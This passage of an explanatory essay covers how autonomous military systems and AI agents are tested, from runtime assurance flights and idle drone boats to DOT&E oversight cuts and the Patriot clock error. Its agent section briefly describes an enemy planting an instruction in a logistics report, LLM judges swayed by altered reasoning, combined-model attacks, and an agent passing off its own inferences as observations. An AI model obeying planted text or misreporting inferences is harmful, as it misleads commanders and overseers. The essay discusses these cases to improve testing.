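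Singletary and colleagues flew this system on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration in 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 ft and then descend through a floor of 18,700 ft. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control throughout.

The acceleration tests show how a proof can depend on its model. In the model, the aircraft's acceleration follows the commanded value without overshooting, so capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the aircraft never exceeds 4 g. In flight, the acceleration overshot by a fraction of a g, so the guarantee did not hold exactly. An excess this small is harmless if the designers have left a margin.

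The backup manoeuvre also needs room. It is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, with radius

R = V²/(g tan φ)

where V is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km. The turn is therefore safe only if that airspace is free of other aircraft, as it usually would be on a test range but might not be in a battle. A steeper bank tightens the turn, but at 75 degrees it takes nearly 4 g to hold altitude.

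Because a person was flying, these tests did not show how the system handles a learned pilot. Other experiments partly fill that gap. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied runtime assurance to a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), small drones imitated a spacecraft inspecting another object, and runtime assurance kept a network safe even though its training had not covered safety. A learned controller may behave differently from a pilot who is deliberately testing the limits. For example, it might stay just short of a limit for hours.

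The X-62A also had the advantage that its safety trips handed control to a trained pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft would need another fallback, and the X-62A flights provide no evidence about how well one would work.

### Drone boats that sat idle

In May 2025, about 30 drone boats reportedly rejected their inputs and sat idle during a US Navy trial. This could have been a designed fail-safe or a software fault that left the boats unable to act. A designed fail-safe should appear in the boats' specification, and their logs should show a rejected input followed by a command to idle. If the software crashed, the logs might simply stop.

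If idling was the fail-safe, the boats may have passed every conformance test. A tester would have sent one boat a bad message, watched it idle and recorded a pass. The designers would have assumed that an idle boat is safe, and perhaps that bad inputs would affect only a few boats at a time. If each boat had an independent 2% chance of idling, the chance of all 30 idling at once would be about one in 10⁵¹. A shared cause, such as the same faulty message or the same software, is far more likely. The Navy could test for this by sending one bad message to the whole fleet at once.

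An incident two months later suggests that an idle boat is not always safe. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The stalled boat's safety depended on other boats avoiding it. This test was separate from the May incident and does not explain why the boats idled then.

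No fallback is right in every case. If the boat idles on bad inputs, an enemy can easily stop it, as with a truck that stops when its radio is jammed. If it ignores bad inputs and keeps going, it may ram a ferry. It needs a reliable position to return to harbour, and jamming may have left it without one. The designers could choose a fallback according to where the boat is and which input has failed, but they would then have more rules to specify and test.

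### AI agents in command and control

An AI agent has far more freedom than the truck's network, which can only choose between "rock" and "grass". It is a program in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal, uses other software to carry them out, and often keeps notes for later or passes work to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised that the system would receive "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

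Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how far existing test methods can support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and from NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions that the practices make about whatever is under test, and proposed ten claims that testers might still be able to support:

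| Group | What existing methods assume | What testers might still show |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes, list the inputs, and fix the set of connected systems | The agent has a limited role; testers can recognise a bad plan from its steps; software checks dangerous actions against rules first |
| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable; results stay valid until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation, find its cause, and correct it in time |
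| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Testers have fresh evidence for the whole; they can observe messages between agents, trace failures, and detect new group behaviour |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | No claim proposed |

Richard and colleagues reviewed practices and did not test any agents. They inferred the weaknesses from what agents can do and from how the documents describe each method. Most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agents, and classified programmes may already do better. The paper is therefore a good guide to where test methods are likely to fail, but not to how often they fail.

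The specifiability group is the closest to the supply truck's problems. One of the paper's scenarios has an agent that tracks the condition of military units and suggests where to send them. Even 12 units can be assigned to five tasks in 5¹², or about 244 million, ways. Testers normally handle this many cases by dividing them into classes whose members should behave alike and trying one or two from each.

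The agent suggests two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other, an hour before the attack, removes the unit screening the main attacking force, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Each reassigns a single unit, so a tester may put them in the same class and try only the first. A tester could create a separate class for screening units, but the danger also depends on timing and on what other units are doing, and the agent can produce combinations that nobody has classified.

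The second assumption, that testers can list the inputs beforehand, fails because the agent decides which reports and databases to consult. In a trial with heavy losses, it may read different sources than it would after light losses, so if its advice gets worse, testers cannot easily tell whether the losses or the sources were responsible. The agent can also mistake text it retrieves for an instruction. An enemy who gains access to a logistics report could add a sentence telling the agent to treat a unit as unavailable, and a check of the report's format would not catch it.

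The third assumption is that the set of connected systems stays fixed. In the scenario, the commander gains new units during the operation, and the agent starts making suggestions about them. The test results apply only to the earlier arrangement. Testers could repeat the tests after each addition, but in a fast campaign the next unit might arrive before they finished.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature. A limited role would be the easiest to explain to a commander. For example, the agent might advise only on moving maintenance and supply units between support areas, and testers could sample conditions within that role. Developers of self-driving cars similarly set operating envelopes, but roads and weather are easier to describe in advance than a battlefield with an enemy on it.

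Testers can judge the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent may recommend a sensible move after consulting the wrong database, and the same mistake could lead to disaster next time. Because people cannot read thousands of records of these steps, some teams use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which the judge's verdict changed when the marking instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In other experiments, altering an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certification.

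The third claim applies runtime assurance to agents. A separate program checks an agent's action just before it becomes a command to other software. For example, the program could block any order that moves a unit assigned to the main attack unless the commander has approved the move. Engineers can test or prove such a rule without predicting everything the agent might suggest. But the rule needs an accurate list of the units assigned to the attack, and it would not stop the agent from sending away the only unit that can repair the attackers' bridge if that unit is not on the list. The program also could not enforce a goal as vague as "win the battle without needless losses".

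Limits on one agent may also fail when several work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% when they attacked either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a strong reason to test the agents together.

Human staff officers also choose their own sources, make unexpected plans and change with experience. Armies manage to rely on them by giving them limited responsibilities, watching them at work and promoting them gradually. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend much the same for autonomous systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate, and compare it to training hospital doctors. The army would first approve the system's least risky ability for supervised use, and the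 system would meanwhile record what it would have done with the riskier ones.

The supply truck could start on depot roads with a soldier following it. At each ford, the soldier would take over while the software recorded whether it would have crossed, stopped or turned back. After a few hundred crossings, engineers would have a useful record of the software's decisions, but they would still not know how it would handle the truck in the current, because the soldier would have driven every crossing.

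### Monitoring after fielding

Engineers run regression tests when somebody declares a software change, but an agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour without a new version. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for successive watches. It passes on its own inferences alongside real observations without distinguishing them, so the relieving officer cannot tell which is which. The configuration record shows no change.

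To detect such changes, engineers need to know how much the behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Suppose that during acceptance testing the truck left the road without good reason on 2% of trips. In a month with 200 trips, the army would expect about four such cases, and chance alone would produce 11 or more only about once in 350 months. Eleven cases should therefore prompt an investigation, although the cause may be a new pothole rather than the software.

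Some monitoring tools continually update their baseline for normal behaviour. This prevents false alarms when conditions change, but it can hide a slow decline. If the truck leaves the road four times in the first month, five in the second and six in the third, each figure looks normal beside the last. At that rate, after a year it would be leaving the road 16 times a month without setting off an alarm. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well.

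Another method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system. Engineers periodically give the copy a sample of inputs from real missions and compare its decisions with those of the system in service. A growing difference suggests that accumulated notes have changed the system's behaviour. The comparison does not reveal mistakes that both versions make, such as driving into a river that is now deeper than the map shows.

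All of these methods need records. Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into autonomous systems from the start, so that exercises and missions can provide evidence that testers could not get otherwise. Records also help engineers repair errors. If an agent has wrongly noted that a bridge is down, deleting the note may not be enough, because other agents may already have used it to plan routes. Engineers also have to find every plan that depends on the note, and trucks may be taking a dangerous detour until they do.

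Richard and colleagues suggest handling the remaining uncertainty by making someone responsible for it and setting conditions under which test evidence expires. The truck's approval might lapse after six months, after any month with 11 unexplained departures from the road, or when the army sends the truck to a new region. A named officer would then have to decide whether to renew the approval, restrict it or take the truck out of service.

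## Testing the mission instead of the document

Before anyone approves the supply truck for service, the army could lend eight trucks to an ordinary supply company for three weeks and see whether the forward unit gets its water. The company's soldiers would load the trucks, plan the routes and make repairs, while other soldiers played an enemy trying to stop the deliveries. Nobody would have to think of the ford or the goats beforehand, as long as the army chose country with rivers and farms.

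This would be an operational test. Under US law, its purpose is to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat. Broadly, equipment is effective if typical military users can carry out their mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it working. Neither term refers to the specification. A truck may therefore be ineffective even if it stops for all 120 boxes, and the army's best supply truck may be one that occasionally hits a box.

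Suppose the trucks attempt 30 deliveries and complete 27 on time. The success rate is 90%, but with so few deliveries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Each truck runs for an average of 12 hours between breakdowns and then needs four hours of repairs, so it is available 12/(12 + 4), or 75%, of the time. On average, six of the eight trucks can drive. If the company needs seven, it cannot rely on this fleet, even if every part meets its own requirement.

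Operational tests are a poor way to find causes. The three late deliveries may have involved different soldiers, routes and weather, and the testers cannot repeat a day with only the weather changed. The tests are also slow and expensive, so it is wasteful to discover the ford in one if a simulation could have revealed it a year earlier. DOT&E therefore recommends that developmental testing also focus on the mission, which sometimes means testing more than compliance with the specification.

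### Who runs the tests and who reviews them

Each US military service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that is separate from the office that buys the equipment. The agency plans and runs the test. For programmes on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E reviews the plans and independently assesses the results. It reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The law requires operational testing before mass production, as *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains. Its publisher, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), campaigns against waste and secrecy in government.

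Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the DIVAD air-defence gun had failed tests. A programme manager who has promised trucks by spring has the same incentive as DIVAD's managers to keep testing short. If she also ran the operational test, she could choose a dry route, a mild week and an experienced company, and still report the results honestly. An independent tester has less reason to choose such easy conditions.

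For major programmes, the law also bars the contractor's employees from the operational test, except to do work they would do in wartime. Otherwise an engineer might restart a frozen computer without telling anyone, and the test would miss a failure that would have left a soldier stranded.

Independence also has drawbacks. Testers from outside the programme may know less about the equipment and, because they are not responsible for the delivery date, may ask for more testing than the remaining doubts justify. Independent review is most useful when the reviewer can challenge both the service's conclusions and its choice of test conditions.

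### The P-8A and its key requirements

The P-8A Poseidon is a US Navy patrol aircraft whose primary mission is to find and sink submarines. It has a human crew, but it shows how equipment can do well against its main requirements and poorly in part of its mission.

The Pentagon calls a programme's most important requirements its "key performance parameters". In May 2013, the Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), a regular progress report, described the aircraft as on track to meet all of them. J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, argued in the introduction to his fiscal 2013 report that the P-8A could meet them all and still have significant shortfalls in its missions. He gave the extreme case of an aircraft that could not find a submarine but would still meet every key parameter, because it was reliable, had radios and self-protection equipment, and could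 carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices that crews drop to detect submarines) the required distance.

The real P-8A was much better than that. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft* judged it effective at searching a small area where other information had already indicated a submarine might be, but not across its full range of tasks. Its flight performance met or exceeded the operational requirements.

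Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, defended the P-8A by saying it was exceeding its key parameters "by a wide margin", but that could be true even if Gilmore was right. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had a better reply. *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014) reports that he accepted the findings as factually correct but said the Navy had always planned to deliver the aircraft's capabilities in stages.

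According to DOT&E, the Navy had waived the requirements for wide-area acoustic search for the operational test, so they had been written down and then postponed. The P-8A is good evidence that a short list of key requirements can leave out most of the mission, but much weaker evidence that a need can go unrecorded.

A key parameter could have covered the mission directly, for example by requiring the aircraft to find a certain kind of submarine within six hours in 80% of attempts. But the result would depend on the sea, the crew and the submarine's captain, none of which Boeing controls, so requirement writers have good reason to prefer range and reliability. Someone then has to check separately whether an aircraft with enough range can find submarines.

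The Pentagon approved full production after the operational test. In a later assessment, DOT&E judged a set of upgrades effective but found that weak sensors still limited surveillance. It also reported that the aircraft had become less suitable since it entered service in 2013, because of increased maintenance and a shortage of critical spare parts. A test of a few new aircraft with full stores of parts would have been unlikely to reveal this decline.

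### The rules for autonomous systems

Two Pentagon documents apply these ideas to autonomy. One is Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" and requires realistic developmental and operational testing. Its aim is to provide confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings against an enemy who adapts.

Manual 5000.101, the operational test manual that took effect in December 2024, applies whether or not a system carries weapons. Its definition of an autonomous system depends on authority to make decisions without human intervention, so it could include a truck with hand-written rules. In the manual, the Department of Defense asks testers for several things that a conformance test would not provide:

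| What the manual requires | What testers might do with the truck |
|---|---|
| Plan for conditions that "may lead the DoD system to operate outside of its expected parameters" | Choose a route with a river and jam the radio |
| Measure "how often the system performed unintended tasks" | Count every departure from the road, even if the water arrives |
| Document "unexpected outcomes that occur in the operational environment" | Record that the truck's lights drew enemy fire |
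| Assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | See whether a soldier unloading the truck can tell that it is about to move, and stop it |

Testers must also keep a data set that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training. For the truck's neural network, they could photograph mossy rocks and not share the pictures. If the developers had the pictures, they could train the network to pass the test without fixing its dependence on colour.

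The clause on unintended tasks requires them to be counted but sets no limit on their number. A truck that leaves the road to avoid a shell crater has performed an unintended task, but the army would want it to do so.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other "advanced types of AI", which the department intends to add when test procedures mature. The behaviour of software that learns from rewards, and of agents built on language models, is especially hard to specify. Directive 3000.09 still covers such software in an autonomous weapon, but it would not apply to an agent that only advises a commander on where to send units.

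### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Hegseth's order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026, the number of authorised posts had risen to 45.

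GAO's figures show that DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. DOT&E had about 2.1 programmes per authorised post before the cuts and about 3.8 after the partial recovery, so the shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The drop of 92 is therefore not a count of programmes that lost oversight they needed.

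The office's action officers told GAO that they had been given more programmes to follow, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said expertise in electronic warfare was particularly short. If a truck is designed to halt when it loses its radio link, a reviewer who knows little about jamming may not notice that the test plan includes no jamming. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

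The officers warned GAO of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Scanlon points out in the Military Times article *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that GAO found a risk, not a proven failure. Undocumented shortfalls are hard to find, so a year without a known case is weak evidence that there are none, but it is not evidence of harm either. After several years, auditors could compare accidents and urgent repairs in programmes that left the list with those in similar programmes that stayed on it.

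### The end of public test reports

Outsiders know about the P-8A's limits largely from the annual reports DOT&E used to publish. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. On 30 July, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified reports, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. People now officially need a military access card to read them.

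The Pentagon's reason was that an adversary could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports and find weaknesses in American equipment. The concern is reasonable. A remark that a truck struggles in water may be harmless on its own, but it becomes useful to someone who also has a map of the truck's routes and a list of the units that own it.

But the removal gave little protection against that. POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August, with only the links gone, and published its own links to them. Anyone who had already downloaded the reports would still have them anyway.

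In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports. They argue that the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version free of distribution controls, and that Congress always meant the public to see it. The Pentagon could meet that legal requirement without putting anything on a public website, because it concerns what Congress must receive. The case for publication depends more on its benefits, since a contractor, a university engineer or an allied army can learn from another programme's mistakes only if they can read about them.

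### A board that can waive test rules

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry describe the board in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), a commentary for the website War on the Rocks. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release.

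The law requires an operational test of a major programme before full production, and the board cannot waive it. The board could apparently waive much of Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09, because both are department policy. Having that power does not mean the board has used it on either document, and the September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software left the department's existing test rules in force. The board has less to waive for language models, because the manual does not cover them.

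A service can also avoid some requirements by buying through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and equipment that the services want quickly. DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, and its action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. Many of these efforts may be too small or too early to need DOT&E's attention, so the low proportion alone doesn't show that the services are evading the rules.

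### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow buying is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In January 2026, he said military AI was a race in which moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect systems. He had earlier estimated that the changes at DOT&E would save $300 million a year.

Suppose the army loses two drivers a month on its ordinary supply trucks. If autonomous trucks would prevent those deaths, delaying them for a three-month operational test would lead to six deaths. Suppose that an undiscovered flaw would kill 20 people before engineers found and repaired it, and that the test would certainly reveal it. The test would then prevent more deaths on average than the delay caused only if the chance of such a flaw were above 6/20, or 30%. A three-week test would lead to about 1.4 deaths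 and be worthwhile if the chance were above 7%.

Nobody knows the chance of a serious flaw in a new autonomous truck, but the example shows that much of the argument for speed is an argument for shorter and earlier tests. In December 2025, GAO similarly recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, and rejected one. Warren and Norcross say it had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026.

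Critics also reply that untested equipment moves the risk from the buyer to the soldier. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Kane and Chaudhry are more sympathetic to the Pentagon. They think it was right to remove many of the old rules but has not built up the staff and facilities to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They add that operators will stop using a model if nobody has found out how it fails.

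The need for speed also does not explain every change. An army in a hurry can send a truck to the front before engineers have fixed a fault that affects it at fords, as long as it tells the drivers' commander to avoid fords. Somebody has to find and record the fault before the army can give that warning. Cutting the people who document shortfalls saves money but makes this kind of early fielding more dangerous.

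### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a separate review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance and help commanders make decisions. The department has more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by an Arizona radio station, gives the results:

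- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

The first result may be good news, since a team that has identified a risk can test for it. The four who reported no such risks could have safer systems or have looked less carefully. The third result is more worrying, because software that nobody monitors can get worse unnoticed. But some projects were at an early stage, when the answer might reasonably be unknown.

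Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The principles also come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

The office responsible for them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and clarify the duties of the council overseeing the work.

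### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The Army's experiments offer some support for the Pentagon's preference for trying equipment early. From 20 to 29 July 2026, more than 8,500 soldiers took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, using nearly 100 new technologies, including small drones, against a resident force that plays the enemy. The experiment had many features of the formal operational test that precedes full production, though it was not one. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes what the soldiers found.

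Before the exercise, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense that the temperature had reached 106°F (41°C) and that the heat would affect anything electronic. During the exercise, soldiers learned how it affected the way they worked. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett found that Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it hovered while he looked for targets, so he had to keep it moving. Other soldiers cooled equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

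The scouts had trained on the plains of Colorado. In the Mojave, ridges blocked their radio links and strong winds limited how far the drones could fly. To restore a link, soldiers sometimes carried the antenna up a hill, where an enemy could see them. One soldier admitted that this might not be wise. A specification for the drone's radio range would probably not mention this danger, because it comes from how soldiers respond when the range falls short.

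On the first day, one team tried to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries to an observation post. The climb exhausted them, and they settled on two. A requirement for total flying time might assume all 11 batteries are available, and a contractor could meet it with 11 on a bench. With two, the soldiers would have less than a fifth of that time.

Engineers could have found some of these problems without a desert exercise. For example, they could have run a hovering drone in a heated chamber and measured when it overheated, at far lower cost. The problems with the hill and the batteries are better reasons to test in the field, because they depend on what tired people choose to carry and where they choose to stand.

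The exercise also had successes. One platoon had lost most of its armoured vehicles by the first day but used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without showing itself. Anduril said it was speeding up changes to the Bolt-M's procedures, software and cooling. If the exercise leads to these changes before the Army buys in quantity, it will have done what the advocates of speed hope for.

The Wall Street Journal was more critical of the exercise. According to a summary by the news site Minval, the newspaper reported overheated servers, batteries that would not recharge, and drones that were not fully autonomous. It also said soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flying time, to save power and avoid losing them. DefenseScoop gives another reason for the short flights: the drones had to share the airspace with other aircraft, so the short flights are weak evidence of bad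 batteries.

People flew most of these drones by video feed, although some could track a target or return on their own after losing their link. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about equipment in soldiers' hands than about autonomous decisions.

It was also hard to tell who or what was at fault. The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. One soldier reported a 30-second delay in Teledyne's Rogue 1, another small drone. The company called the report "suspect" and said it had been given very little time to train the operators. In an operational test, a mistake that ordinary soldiers often make counts against the equipment. But soldiers who have barely used a drone are not typical of those who will have it for years, so the Army would have to repeat the test with trained operators before concluding that the Rogue 1 is too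 slow.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command tries to separate such causes by comparing soldiers' reports with the equipment's digital logs. It concentrated on the Army's new command network at Fort Irwin, and in August it had no results to share.

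## Deciding whether a gap is a bug or a design omission

When an odd result appears, such as the 30-second delay that a soldier reported in the Mojave, somebody in the programme has to determine whether it will happen again, whether the specification allows it, how much harm it could do, who should fix it and who should pay for the repair. Engineers call this work triage.

### A procedure for triage

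A team can take each surprising result through six steps:

1. Reproduce it. Repeat the run with the same software version, settings and conditions. If the behaviour does not recur, keep the report open and note how many repeats were clean.
2. Compare the behaviour with the specification. If they differ, there is a bug.
3. Compare the specification with the need, even if there is a bug. If a conforming system would still fail its users, there is a design omission. If the system conforms and its users lose nothing, close the report.
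4. Assign a severity, based on the worst outcome that could credibly follow in service and how often it might happen.
5. Assign a cause, which might be a line of code, a sensor, a set of training photographs, a rule or an assumption.
6. Choose a remedy. The team can repair the code, change the requirement, restrict use or accept the risk. It should then test the remedy and add the case to the regression tests.

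The army should not wait for all six before acting on a danger to life. It can restrict the truck on the day of the report and lift the restriction when the team has finished.

The Department of Defense recommends that failure reports record what caused each failure and how to reproduce it. A team that cannot reproduce a failure has only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If a fault appears in one run in ten, five repeats will all be clean 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The team would need 29 clean repeats to bring that chance below 5%.

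### The truck halted in the river

Suppose testers cut a supply truck's radio link 10 m before a ford, and the truck stops in midstream. One tester reports "lost link near river, truck stuck". A second team cuts the link at a different point, sees nothing wrong and nearly closes the report. When the team repeats the test three times using the exact position from the truck's log, the truck gets stranded every time.

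The log also shows that the brakes came on 10 seconds after the link failed and that the truck then held its position. The link-loss rule requires this, so there is no bug. But following the rule left the truck stopped in a river, unable to deliver the supplies the army needs. The rule itself is at fault, so this is a design omission.

The severity is high, even though the test ford was only 20 cm deep and the testers drove the truck out. In service, a river could carry off the truck, its cargo and perhaps a soldier who wades in to save them. At the earlier estimate of one stranding in 400 trips, eight trucks that each make one trip a day would have about seven strandings a year between them, even if no enemy jams the radio. The strandings happen because the rule's author assumed that a halted truck is safe.

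The army has to change the link-loss rule before a programmer changes the code, for example to make the truck drive on to the next marked stopping place. If the programmer made the truck keep moving in water without that change, the truck would break the rule and fail its next conformance test. Until the new version passes its tests, the army can keep the trucks off routes with fords. The Department of Defense describes a formal way to do this, called task-based certification, in which a system receives approval for one task at a time. An officer with enough authority could also accept the risk, perhaps because the forward unit has no other way to get water.

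The classification can depend on one word. If the rule had required the truck to "halt safely", the army would say that stopping in a river violated the rule, and the contractor would reply that nobody had defined "safely" or given the truck a way to detect water. Both would have a point, and the team should record the wording as ambiguous instead of forcing the gap into either category, bug or design omission.

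Some test results involve both a bug and a design omission. Suppose the timer runs for 14 seconds instead of the specified 10. That is a bug, and at 3 m/s the truck travels 12 m further before it brakes. With the timer corrected, the truck could still end up in the river if the link failed closer to the water.

### Classification schemes

When a test programme produces hundreds of findings, engineers need labels they can count. One classification in IEEE 1044, a standard for classifying software anomalies, sorts defects into wrong (incorrect or inconsistent), missing (needed but absent) and extra (present but not needed). The labels apply to documents as well as code, so an engineer can record a missing rule about water as a defect in the specification even if the code has no defects. The standard also has separate entries for the activity in which the defect was introduced and the one in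 which it was found.

Researchers at IBM developed Orthogonal Defect Classification in the early 1990s. The programmer who repairs a defect picks one type from a short list, based on the repair. Setting a value correctly is an "assignment" repair, adding a test for bad input is a "checking" repair, and adding a capability that the design lacked is a "function" repair. The programmer also marks whether the code was missing or incorrect. Counts of these repairs help managers judge a project's progress. If 12 of the truck's last 20 repairs added missing functions, the design is probably still unfinished. The scheme classifies software repairs, so it works less well for an omission that the army resolves by changing a drill or a map.

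Under ISO 21448, a car-industry standard, the truck's halt in the river counts as an insufficient specification, and a camera blinded by low sun counts as insufficient performance. Ordinary coding errors fall under a different car standard.

US military testers and users file deficiency reports, which classify problems mainly by consequence. Broadly, a Category I deficiency could kill or severely injure someone, destroy or badly damage the system, or critically reduce a unit's readiness for combat. Category II covers other deficiencies. A separate class, enhancements, covers changes that would improve the system but are not necessary for its mission.

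| Scheme | Truck halts in the river | Timer runs for 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1044 | Missing, in the specification | Wrong, in the code |
| Orthogonal Defect Classification | Function, missing | Assignment, incorrect |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient specification | Outside the standard |
| US deficiency report | Category I | Category II, unless the extra distance could kill someone |

The triage procedure needs more than one classification scheme. Managers can use a deficiency category to judge how urgent a problem is, but not to trace where it came from. The label "missing" helps designers decide where to look, but they need a separate severity rating to judge whether the problem could cause someone to drown.

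For reliability tests, the US Army holds failure scoring conferences, where representatives of the buyer, the users and the testers review each incident. They use criteria written before the test to decide whether it counts as a failure, how serious it was, and whether to attribute it to the hardware, the software, the crew or something else. These decisions can change the test result. Suppose the supply company's trucks must average at least 15 hours between breakdowns, but they break down 30 times in 360 hours, an average of 12. If the conference attributes six of the breakdowns to crew error, only 24 count, the average rises to 15 hours, and the trucks pass without being modified.

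Some of those six may have been the crew's fault, but if six trained soldiers made the same mistake with the same switch, blaming the crew hides a defect in the switch. Writing the criteria in advance makes it harder to adjust them after a disappointing result, though they can't be used to classify a kind of incident that nobody foresaw.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the Dhahran air base, never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the software handled time.

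When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and searched only the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object was there, the software confirmed the track. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last detection.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out from GAO's figures that the stored value was

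0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

This is too small by about one part in a million. After t seconds of continuous running, the calculated time was therefore wrong by t × 2⁻²⁰ seconds. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so the error was 0.343 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
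| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 mph GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 m. The outcome would have been the same at either speed, because Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The shift at 100 hours was roughly five times that limit.

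### Two readings of the clock error

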